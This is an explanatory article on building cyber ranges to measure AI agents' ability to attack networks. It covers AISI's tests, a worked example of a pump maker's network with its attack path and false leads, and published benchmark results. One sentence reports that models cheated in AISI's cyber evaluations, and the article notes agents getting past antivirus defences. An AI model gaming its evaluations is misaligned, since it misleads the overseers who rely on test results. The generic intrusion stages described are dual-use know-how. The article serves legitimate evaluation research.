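# Cyber Ranges for AI: Building Tests of Offensive Capability That Give Early Warning

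## Cyber ranges and the other ways of testing an AI attacker

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which people or programs can carry out attacks while evaluators measure how far they get. *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* (Hwang and Bush, 2015), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory study for the US Department of Defense, compares it to a missile or firing range. For most of their history, cyber ranges served soldiers, security staff and the makers of security products. AI evaluators now use them to test whether an AI model can carry an attack through a whole network on its own.

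Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that often tests new models before their release. AISI moved from written questions to short security puzzles and then to ranges, because a model that can do each part of an attack may not be able to combine them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a better protected one.

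### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker might want to steal an industrial pump maker's drawings of an unreleased pump from a server that only the design engineers can reach. Security specialists divide an attack like this into stages, whose names vary slightly between authors. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study of AI attackers by the consultancy Booz Allen, lists seven stages.

In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the company, such as which machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. Initial access is the first entry, say to a laptop in the sales office. The attacker then establishes a foothold, which is a way to keep that access when the laptop restarts. Credential access means obtaining passwords or other proofs of identity that belong to someone else. Privilege escalation means gaining greater rights, for example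 going from those of an ordinary sales clerk to those of an administrator. Lateral movement means moving from one machine to another, here from the sales office towards the engineers' part of the network. The last stage is the objective, which is a copy of the drawings in this story and, in Booz Allen's typical case, control of the domain, the central system that controls who can log in to what.

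Attackers seldom work through the list once and in order. They have to do new reconnaissance on each machine they reach, and a password that doesn't work on anything in the sales office may be useful two machines later.

A longer attack chain is harder to complete, even if the individual stages are no harder. An attacker with a 90% chance of getting through each stage, and no second tries, would get through all seven about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Over 32 steps, the length of AISI's range The Last Ones, the figure drops to about 3%. Attackers do get second tries, so these figures are not predictions for any particular model. But a second try only helps an attacker who notices that the first one failed and remembers what else looked promising, and tests of single skills barely measure that ability.

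### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it has to work as an agent that runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next action. The software around the model, called the scaffold, makes this possible by passing the commands to a machine, returning the output, and supplying tools, memory and instructions.

Every result therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, and the scaffold can make a large difference. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), engineers spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, which raised its success rate on a set of development tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original needed.

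A model reads and writes in fragments of words called tokens. The token budget is the number of tokens it may use in one attempt, and evaluators treat it as a measure of computing effort. AISI has run its puzzles with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, and its ranges with up to 100 million. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token range attempt at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A criminal group could afford many such attempts, so a test with a low budget can easily understate what the same model would do for an attacker.

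### Five kinds of test

The cheapest test is a question set, a list of written questions with graded answers. An evaluator worried about the pump company would ask how an intruder on a sales laptop might reach an engineering server, and would score the reply. A good reply shows that the model has the relevant knowledge, but not whether it could act on it or cope if the usual route was closed. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the work of the institute's cyber team, Ghanem (2025) recalls that most evaluations in 2023 took this form and that his team soon moved past it.

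A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained security puzzle that requires the model to act. The model scores by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag", from a vulnerable machine. Security enthusiasts have long played CTFs for sport. For the pump company, an evaluator might copy a single web server with a flaw and place a flag behind the flaw. This would test whether the model can exploit that flaw, but not how it would choose a server to attack or what it would do with the access afterwards.

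A computer can grade a CTF by checking for the string, which is a great practical advantage. Public CTFs also come with a free human baseline, since hundreds of players may have tried them. Ghanem lists several drawbacks. Players publish their solutions, so a model may have seen the answer in training. Most tasks run only on Linux servers, while company networks are full of Windows machines. The few machines in a typical task can all reach one another, so there is little to explore and there are few false trails. Hardly any CTF includes the monitoring that an intruder would have to evade. Scoring is all or nothing, so evaluators add intermediate checkpoints or read the logs to see how far a failed attempt got. The logs of successful attempts matter too, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

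For a cyber range, the evaluator builds the whole pump company: the sales laptops, the login servers, the engineers' section and the drawings. The agent starts on one machine with an objective. The evaluator can watch it find a password, fail to work out where to use it, and waste half its budget on a printer. Ghanem stresses that backtracking and carrying discoveries from one part of the network to another are what separate a range from a puzzle.

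Ranges differ in what they leave out, depending on their design. The ones AISI described in mid-2026 assumed compromise, meaning that the attacker started with access to the network. They had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. Success on these ranges is evidence about attacks on small, poorly defended networks. Failure is harder to interpret because AISI concedes that it cannot tell from the record of completed steps whether the agent lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long operation.

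A human uplift study includes the human attacker that the tests so far leave out. It estimates uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with AI help than without it, usually by randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without a model. For example, forty people with modest computer skills might try to reach the pump drawings, half of them with an AI assistant. The comparison could show that a person can supply the step at which the agent stalls, or that novices cannot make use of a model that performs well alone. AISI has used this method in biology, where the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for a group with only the internet.

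Uplift studies take time and need many participants with the right background, while models change every few months. This may partly explain why these studies remain rarer than automated tests. Ghanem gives another reason for his own team, which scaled back studies of fraud and phishing because it considered those risks well evidenced already. A range score is no substitute for an uplift study. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that AISI's December test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

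Finally, the pump company could invite the evaluators to attack its real network. This would expose the agent to things that simulations tend to omit, such as forgotten old machines, employees with odd habits and a security team that may not be paying attention. It would also put the pumps at risk. Hwang and Bush rule out experiments on real systems when the tester cannot get reliable access, when nobody can tolerate the possible side effects, or when the system is too complex to isolate and instrument what matters. Trends would also be hard to follow, because a company's network changes from month to month and next year's model would face a different test. AISI said in April 2026 that it would also track how AI-assisted attacks perform on real systems when the owners commission them.

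AISI's comparison of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, suggests that puzzles and ranges give different results. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's puzzles, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, equalled Opus 4.5 on the puzzles but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. AISI treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it rests on far fewer environments. Still, both models compared less well on ranges than on puzzles, as one would expect if an attack across a network requires more than the skills the puzzles test.

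### AISI's capture-the-flag suite

AISI calls its collection of CTFs the narrow cyber suite. By July 2026 it held 96 tasks. They cover finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography, and attacks on websites. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a human would typically need. For comparisons with older models, it uses a fixed subset of 70 tasks, divided as follows.

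| Tier | Human experience typically needed | Tasks in the 70-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Progress up these tiers was slow and then very fast. In late 2023 models succeeded at apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time; by the third quarter of 2025 the best ones averaged 50%. No model completed any expert-level task before April 2025, but one did so in the following three months. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five attempts with up to 50 million tokens each.

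The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news report on AISI's next evaluation, gives expert-level scores for four models:

| Model | Success rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

Mythos Preview's score fell from 73% to 68.6% between the two reports, which moves it from first place to second, behind GPT-5.5. The Decoder does not explain the drop, and AISI's April post predates the lower figure, so the reason is unconfirmed.

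All four percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of successes in 105 attempts, which is what 21 expert tasks with five attempts each would produce. This is an inference from the rounding, and AISI's full suite may be made up differently. If it is right, 68.6% means 72 successes, and 73% on the same tasks would mean 77. A difference of five successes could arise by chance when the same test is repeated, or from a change in the tasks or grading. A later version of the model is a less likely cause, since AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model) did better on cyber tests than the earlier one. The Decoder describes even the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as within the margin of error. It is safest to compare models only within one report and to treat these two as level.

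The bigger problem for the suite is saturation, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of the tasks and their scores no longer distinguish them. According to The Decoder, every current frontier model had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5 reached 99% at practitioner level. Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks, which AISI expects to take a human expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task the newest models can manage. The suite can still measure weaker models, as it did with GLM-5.2, but AISI needed a harder test for the strongest ones.

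### Ranges before language-model agents

Cyber ranges were in use before anyone tested AI attackers on them. In 2015, Hwang and Bush called the idea relatively new, but the US military already had several ranges and wanted more. According to their study, developers used ranges to test new equipment and software before fielding it. Commanders and network defenders trained on them, sometimes as part of large military exercises, against an "opposition force" of people who played the enemy. Hwang and Bush saw the range as a middle way between the real network, which is realistic but dangerous and hard to control, and a pure computer simulation, which is easy to repeat but leaves a lot out.

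These ranges mostly used attackers to measure the defence. The metrics that Hwang and Bush propose include how often an intruder opened a protected directory, how long the system delayed him, and how accurately its alarms identified him. An AI range measures the attacker instead, so the evaluator keeps the network the same and changes the attacker from one test to the next. A range that worked well for rehearsing a defence may therefore rank attackers poorly, for instance if it contains one obvious weakness that every competent intruder will find.

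Ghanem makes a similar complaint about the commercial ranges that AISI looked at. He says their largest market is training and education, and he considers the ranges a good starting point for AI tests. But a training range often exists to demonstrate one particular vulnerability and gives the student few other things to try. An attack on a company network is open-ended, and much of it is tedious searching that may lead nowhere. Course designers leave out this searching, but evaluators want to include it because it may be where models differ most from people.

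Ghanem says another group of ranges was designed too closely around the AI of a few years earlier, the reinforcement-learning agents of the early 2020s, which learn by trial and reward. He names no products, but he describes a weakness of ranges that software assembles from a stock of standard flaws. Such ranges can offer many routes, but their contents rarely form a coherent story, in which a document on one machine reveals how another part of the network fits together. Such a document may be the most useful thing on the network for an agent that can read.

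Ranges for people and ranges for AI have since become less distinct. SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025) reports that a cybersecurity training company has opened a range where human operators and AI agents work through the same environments side by side. AISI went to the American security firm SpecterOps for help with its own ranges. In a brochure for its training business, SpecterOps (2026) contrasts the environments it built to challenge experienced professionals with synthetic scenarios for automated testing. The brochure is marketing, but it includes a note from AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the ranges that the institute's research relies on.

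## Building the simulated network

The designer of a cyber range starts with a concern about a particular kind of attack and has to translate it into machines, connections and files. The order of these decisions matters because each one limits the next. Suppose an evaluator wants to rebuild the pump maker's network with about ten machines.

### The threat and the company

The designer first writes a threat model, a description of who is attacking, what they can afford and what they want. For the pump maker, the attacker might be a small criminal group that has bought stolen access to a salesperson's laptop. The group can spend about $500 on an AI model, has no accomplice in the company, and wants the drawings in order to sell them to a competitor. Much of the design follows from this threat model. The agent starts with access to the salesperson's laptop, its objective is to obtain the drawings,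 and at AISI's price the $500 covers five attempts of 100 million tokens each.

An evaluator who uses a ready-made test also adopts its designers' threat model. Ghanem says AISI commissioned its own puzzles before adapting any public ones because it thought it had a better understanding of the risks it wanted to model than competition organisers did.

The designer then picks an organisation to imitate, including its faults. The pump maker has 150 employees and two overworked administrators. Old passwords still work, documents sit in the wrong folders, and the backup system has extensive access rights that nobody remembers the reason for. A bank or a power station would have different faults. A power station would also need simulated versions of the controllers that run its machinery, so that evaluators could see whether the agent had affected those controllers.

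Getting such details right takes people who know real networks. AISI built its harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Ghanem suspects that realistic simulated networks are rare because the people who could build them are busy defending real ones, which he thinks is probably a good thing.

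### Containers or virtual machines

The next decision is what to build the machines from. Most CTFs use containers, which are packaged programs that have their own files and network addresses but share the core of the host's operating system. Containers start quickly and use little memory, but the result is usually the flat, all-Linux network that Ghanem criticises, in which every machine can reach every other.

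An agent can find everything in such a network with a quick scan, so it never has to take over an unimportant machine to reach a valuable one. AISI considered fixing part of this by adding software to imitate firewalls between groups of containers. It decided against this because AISI would still have struggled to run anything other than Linux or to install realistic defensive monitoring. Many companies depend on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing who can log in to what, which runs on Windows.

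AISI chose virtual machines instead. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor runs many of them on one physical server. At the time of Ghanem's talk, his team was using Proxmox, an open-source hypervisor platform. It let them run almost any operating system, arrange the network as they liked, and install unpatched software fairly safely.

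Martucci (2025), in a poster on a container-based teaching range at Karlstad University in Sweden, reports serving 42 students and eight guests from a single 40-core server. One simulated world could hold more than 100 hosts, and a reset took 30 seconds on average, but Windows support was still only planned. Virtual machines can also differ from the systems they imitate. Help Net Security notes that AISI left a group of Windows protections off in Zero Energy, including one that guards stored login credentials, because they worked badly under nested virtualization.

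Container networks don't have to be flat, though. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) present a public set of ranges from Fudan University in China, built entirely from containers, in which each network has three to seven segments. They say they leave out attacks on Windows domains. Ghanem's complaint about flat networks is therefore mostly about how people usually build container ranges, but his complaint about Windows is harder to answer with containers.

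The pump maker's salespeople and engineers use Windows, so its range needs virtual machines. The ten machines might look like this:

| Machine | System | Segment | Purpose in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales laptop 1 | Windows | Office | The agent starts here |
| Sales laptop 2 | Windows | Office | False lead: an expired password |
| Print server | Linux | Office | False lead: easy to take over, but a dead end |
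| Login server | Windows | Servers | Necessary service, properly secured |
| File server | Windows | Servers | Holds a misfiled document with a wiki password |
| Internal wiki | Linux | Servers | Explains how the company backs up its engineers' files |
| Backup server | Linux | Servers | Has a faulty script written by the company |
| Engineer's workstation | Windows | Engineering | Has access to the drawings |
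| Licence server | Linux | Engineering | False lead: looks important, holds nothing |
| Drawing server | Linux | Engineering | Holds the unreleased pump |

### Laying out the attack

How a network is segmented determines which machines are worth attacking. Here the office laptops can reach the server segment but not the engineering segment. Only the backup server can open a connection into the engineering segment, and it can reach only the workstation. The drawing server accepts connections only from the workstation. An intruder who wants the drawings therefore has to go through the backup server, which is not an obvious target.

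The agent starts with an ordinary salesperson's account on the first laptop, a setup known as assumed compromise. Ghanem's reasons for this choice are that attackers have many ways to get in and that his team wanted to know what a model could do afterwards. His ranges had no simulated employees for the agent to trick. The designer also has to decide which tools the agent has on its machine and whether it can reach the internet.

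A small error in the network can change where a model effectively starts without anyone noticing. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI's next version will test one starting position outside the network and one inside. Running both would show separately how well a model gets in and what it does once inside.

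For the objective, Ghanem wants ranges to check real effects where they can, such as whether the agent has moved data out. In the pump maker's range, the agent succeeds when a complete copy of one particular drawing arrives at a machine the attacker controls. Liu and colleagues instead set the goal of taking over as many machines as possible. That goal suits a broad measurement of skill, but it rewards an agent for breaking into the print server, where a thief after drawings would lose time.

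The designer can now plan the attack path, most easily by working backwards from the objective. The planted path through the pump maker has five steps. The agent first finds the misfiled document, which gives it a password for the wiki. It learns from the wiki that the backup server collects files from the engineers' workstation every night. It then takes control of the backup server through the faulty script, uses the backup system's excessive rights to get into the workstation, and copies the drawing from there.

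Each step in an attack path has to supply what the next one needs. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of dependency between steps. A capability dependency is unmet if, for example, a flaw only lets the attacker read files but the next step requires running commands. A runtime dependency is unmet if the next attack is possible in principle but fails in practice, because a firewall blocks the reply or the captured machine lacks a necessary tool. AISI's Zero Energy had no planted path, so its designers didn't have to plan these dependencies, but they couldn't be sure beforehand that a solution existed.

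False leads come last because they have to look as promising as the real path. The expired password on the second laptop, for example, should seem as likely to work as the valid one. Evidence from AgentCyberRange supports Ghanem's view that tedious searching separates models from people. Its agents spent many steps on machines that had no exploitable weakness. Liu and colleagues would expect an experienced tester to decide whether to move on by looking at a machine's services and likely value.

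### Checking and resetting the range

Before testing any model on the range, the designer needs a reference solution, usually a script that carries out the planted path from start to finish. Without one, the designer can't tell a broken range from a weak model. AISI's *Configuration Validation*, a guide to its testing software, describes how a change in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools, made many evaluations impossible to solve. Running the solution scripts regularly would have caught the fault early. AISI advises against using inside knowledge in these scripts. A script for the pump maker that goes straight to the right folder would confirm that the password works, but not that anyone could find it.

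Even a good script proves only that one path exists. Human testers who don't know the plan can find others, because they will try things the designer never considered. They may discover that a forgotten default password opens the drawing server directly, or that nobody understands the wiki page. Evaluators can also use the testers' times as a baseline for the models. AISI had to recruit people to get such times for its own puzzles. SpecterOps' sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, offers commercial ranges with known solutions and comparisons with human completion rates.

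After each attempt, the evaluator has to restore the whole network. An agent may have changed passwords, crashed a service or left its own tools behind, and the next agent could benefit from any of these. Evaluators usually restore virtual machines from a saved copy. Liu and colleagues' software gives every attempt its own copy of the target and cleans up afterwards. Changing the passwords and network layout each time also helps, because an answer leaked from one attempt then won't work in another. Martucci's range similarly gives each student a different flag.

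Much of this work is the same for every range. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* announces an open-source package for building and running tests of AI agents on cyber tasks, intended to keep evaluators from repeating that work. According to the announcement, each team was writing its own code to set up machines, connect models and launch runs, which took time away from designing the environments and made results hard to reproduce.

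An evaluator sets up a test in Inspect Cyber with just two configuration files, which AISI's *Evaluation Configuration* describes. One file contains the test's name, its correct answer, the agent's instructions and a list of files to copy in. The other specifies the machines and how they connect. A test can have several variants, so the evaluator could run the pump maker's range with two different prompts, or add a protection to the backup server, without rebuilding the range. One variant holds the reference solution, which a built-in function runs to check that it earns full marks.

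Inspect Cyber works with containers and with Proxmox virtual machines. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* suggests simple containers for getting started, Kubernetes (a system for managing large numbers of containers) for more complex environments, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. Inspect Cyber standardises the framework around a range. Two teams could both follow it perfectly and still produce networks of very different realism, because the designer has to create the threat, the clues and the false leads.

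### Hand-built or generated

Skilled people would need weeks to build the pump maker's range, which is a single network, whereas software can generate hundreds of networks. In the simplest version, which *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) uses to train defensive agents, a program randomly picks the number of segments and the number and type of machines in each.

Ghanem objects that the contents of generated ranges rarely form a coherent story, and this objection applies to the pump maker. A generator would be unlikely to produce a wiki page about backups, because the page is not a weakness and makes sense only to someone who knows what else is in the network. Designers can place such clues only if they plan the company as a whole.

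The failures in AgentCyberRange suggest that these clues matter. In one range, the planned path began at the company's wiki. Agents took over the machine that ran it but failed to search the wiki systematically for credentials to the company's code repository, a weakness that a range without a readable wiki could not have exposed. None of the six systems tested got through without hints, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed specifically for this kind of attack.

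There is also a good case for generating networks. *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (2020) argues that reusing one scenario drastically reduces its value for training, citing a Michigan range that had a single fictional town of four buildings. The problem is worse for AI models, because a single published solution can spoil a fixed network for every later model. A generator can replace that network, and it can keep the goal constant while the network changes. In *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026), for example, the scenarios share objectives that participants can reach in different ways.

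Jiang and colleagues, from Peking University, Huawei and Southeast University, built RangeFactory, a system that assembles simulated networks from real, published vulnerabilities that other researchers have already packaged in containers. AI agents attack each vulnerability separately and record what the break-in makes possible. The system then looks for combinations in which each break-in supplies what the next one needs, places them in a three-layer network, and has another agent attempt the whole path. It keeps only the networks that this agent completes.

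In a sample of 200 generated networks, 190 passed the technical checks, but the agent could complete the attack in only 120. Without the final test, in which the agent attempts the attack, the other 70 would have entered the collection with no evidence that anyone could solve them. When the researchers combined vulnerabilities at random, 4% of the networks passed. Altogether, the researchers kept 1,148 of 1,840 candidates. Deploying a candidate and running the first test took 16.2 minutes on average, not counting the earlier work on the individual vulnerabilities.

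The 1,148 networks contain 287 different attack paths, each in four versions that differ only in the surrounding machines. An evaluator can therefore measure how a larger network affects an agent's chances of success while the attack stays the same. This comparison isn't possible with seven or eight hand-built ranges that differ in everything.

The paths are still simple. Jiang and colleagues describe them as linear chains of published vulnerabilities in containers, and attackers can seldom reach a real company's secrets by such a direct route. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists as an open problem that generated ranges may be "structurally correct but substantively limited". Language models could weaken Ghanem's objection, since a model can write a plausible wiki for an entire company, but someone would still have to check that the clues match the network and lead where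 they should. For now, it may be best to write the attack path and its clues by hand and use software to generate the rest.

### The AgentCyberRange results

Apart from generated collections, AgentCyberRange is the largest public attempt to build realistic networks by hand among the AI work discussed so far. Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, helped build it. The first of its two parts contains 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. Of these, 18 were unknown to the public when the team found them, and 56 were already public. The team planted the other 36 behind ordinary application functions, so that an agent would have to explore to find them. The second part has eight ranges with 156 internal machines, of which 113 are decoys. A typical range has about 20 machines, with three to six on the intended path.

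Liu and colleagues tested six models, each in a scaffold. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, Qwen-3.7-Max and Kimi-2.6 ran in their own developers' scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent had 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a range, with a limit of two hours. The team also repeated the tests with hints. At the highest hint level for the ranges, the agent received a map of the network and a list of specific weaknesses. The table gives the average success rates over three attempts at each task.

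| Model | Web, no hints | Web, most hints | Ranges, no hints | Ranges, most hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 13.0% |

The range percentages probably measure the share of machines captured, because the single-attempt scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 41, close to the 43 machines on the attack paths. If so, GPT-5.5's score of 31.7% means it typically captured 13 of 41 machines. It does not mean that GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the ranges. The best agents captured nearly everything in some ranges and got no further than the entry point in others. The figures for Opus 4.7 exclude 12 attempts that ended when the model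 refused on safety grounds. All six models are older than the two that solved Zero Energy, so the scores are weak evidence of what current frontier models can do.

The hints show where the agents struggled. In the web applications, telling GPT-5.5 which addresses were vulnerable doubled its score to 32.1%, and also naming the type of flaw added almost nothing. Its main difficulty was finding the right page. It detected 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. In the ranges, a map of the network raised GPT-5.5's score only from 31.7% to 32.5%, and Opus 4.7 did worse with the map. Scores improved clearly only when the agents were told which weaknesses to look for.

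Results varied a great deal from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.5 found 31 different web vulnerabilities over three attempts, but only 17 of them more than once. In one range, its attack on a service failed when it used a standard tool but succeeded on another attempt when it wrote its own attack program. This variation can change how models rank, since Kimi-2.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 12.2% on a single attempt at the ranges but averaged 5.7% and 15.0% over three.

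Some of the ranges have limited defences: antivirus software that blocks common attack programs, machines that restart from time to time and disconnect the intruder, or decoy services that raise an alarm. When antivirus software deleted a program that an agent was using to get back into a machine, the agent could alter the program and quickly regain access. Liu and colleagues conclude that simply blocking known malicious files is often not enough. The same agents repeatedly triggered the decoys, leaving warnings in the logs. The evidence is observed behaviour, without a separate success rate, so it shows that agents can get past basic antivirus software but not how often.

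### Three shortcuts

If an agent completes the pump maker range as specified, the evaluator learns that it found its way from one salesperson's laptop, with nobody watching, through a small and badly maintained network to data that the company had tried to separate from the rest. The agent did this without knowing the path beforehand, and for a sum that the criminals could afford. A designer who is short of time could simplify the range in several ways. Agents could still complete each simplified version, but their success would be weaker evidence of offensive capability.

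Putting all ten machines on one flat network is the quickest way to save effort, but the agent could then see the drawing server from the laptop and attack it directly, or try every password it found on every machine. It might not need the wiki page or the backup server. A success would show that the model can find and exploit a weak machine among ten, but not that it can use one machine to reach another. Fewer steps would also make success more likely. If each step has a 90% chance of success, an agent completes five steps 59% of the time and two steps 81% of the time.

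Jiang and colleagues measured something close to this difference. Their strongest model, Kimi-K3, captured the first machine in 73.8% of runs and all three in 55.7%. GPT-5.6-Luna, the weakest of the four models they tested, captured the first in 44.3% and all three in 23.5%. A test that ended at the first machine would have made it look nearly twice as capable. The four models ranked in the same order at both points, so a flat range may rank models correctly while exaggerating what all of them could do to a real company.

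If the designer keeps the segments but removes the false leads (the second laptop, the print server and the licence server), every machine the agent finds except the login server lies on the path. The agent can then succeed by attacking whatever it sees next. A success would show that the model can carry out the steps of the attack, but not that it can choose which machines to attack.

An agent with plenty of tokens can follow every false lead, but one with a tight budget may run out before it reaches the right machine. Removing the false leads would therefore inflate the scores of wasteful models most. When Jiang and colleagues enlarged their networks from about seven visible machines to about 50, success rates fell by roughly ten percentage points and the number of actions rose by 51–74%. The extra machines were ordinary background systems, and false leads designed to be tempting could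 well have a larger effect.

The last shortcut is to replace the company's faulty backup script with a well-known vulnerability in a commercial product. This saves the designer from inventing a flaw, and attackers do exploit old vulnerabilities that companies have failed to fix. But a model may have read about this one many times in training. A success would then show that it can recognise an outdated product and apply a published method. That would be a warning to companies that neglect their updates, but much weaker evidence of the risk to those that install them promptly.

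Using public vulnerabilities doesn't by itself make a range easy. All the vulnerabilities in Jiang and colleagues' networks were public, but Kimi-K3 completed only 15.4% of the networks when told just the entrance and the goal, and 20.1% when given a map. The rate rose to 55.7% when the instructions also named the services and their vulnerabilities and gave the necessary passwords. The researchers caution that familiarity with the published vulnerabilities may account for part of the increase. The pump maker's backup server would give the agent much of the same help if its login page showed the product name and version number.

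## Scoring an attack

Suppose an agent runs out of tokens after taking over the pump maker's backup server but before reaching the drawings. It has completed three of the five planned steps and stolen nothing. An evaluator could score this attempt 0% or 60%, and the choice affects how the model compares with one that usually fails early but occasionally succeeds. Evaluators mostly choose among six measures.

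| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final completion | Whether the agent reached the objective | How far failed attempts got |
| Steps or milestones | How many points on the attack path the agent passed | Differences in difficulty between steps |
| Tokens | How much text the model read and wrote | The price of a token, which differs widely between models |
| Money | The cost of an attempt, or of a success | The work of setting up the agent |
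| Elapsed time | Hours from start to finish | How much of the time the agent spent waiting for computers |
| Estimated human time | How long a skilled person would need for the same attack | Whether work that is slow for people is hard for a model |

The criminals in the pump maker's threat model would care most about completion, since a theft that stops after three of five steps earns them nothing. But completion is a coarse measure of progress, because a model could go from finishing one step to finishing four and still score zero.

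Counting steps records that improvement but gives every step equal weight. Opening a misfiled document counts as much as breaking into the backup server through a script that nobody outside the company has seen. A model that reads well but can't exploit software would score 40% every time and might never get further. If an agent departs from the designers' path, the evaluator also has to decide whether to credit the milestones it skipped. For example, an agent that attacks the backup server without reading the wiki skips two.

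Elapsed time matters because defenders need to know how long they have to respond, but it is hard to compare between tests. For an AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had to convert other evaluators' time and turn limits into tokens. In their runs, a 3.3-hour limit for one programming test came to about 7.3 million tokens, but the figure would have been different on faster servers.

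Estimates of how long tasks take people make results easier to understand, but they are often informed guesses. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its puzzles and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges show that the number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty. The Last Ones simulates an intrusion into a company, with 32 steps across four sections of a network and about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network but no passwords, and its final objective is a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps, yet models took longer to solve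 it.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The Decoder then reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten. In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. In the same post, AISI credited GPT-5.5 with three completions of The Last Ones instead of two. AISI didn't explain the change, which could reflect new attempts or a different judgement about an old one.

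Open-weight models have since begun to complete the range. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with AISI to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts (CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | 95% interval | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Not completed |
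| GPT-5.5, original count | Spring | 2 of 10 | 6–51% | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, revised count | May | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | No completion reported |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | No result reported |

Comparing models by average steps gives a somewhat different result from comparing them by completions. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Most of its lead came from the three completions. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, just one more than Opus 4.6, but it completed the range once, while Opus 4.6 had no completions in April.

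An average can also hide a single difficult step that stops most attempts. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Its average would be the same whether step 12 alone requires a skill it lacks or the next ten steps are all difficult. But a small improvement in the skill needed for step 12 could produce a large jump in its score in the first case, and would gain it only one step in the second.

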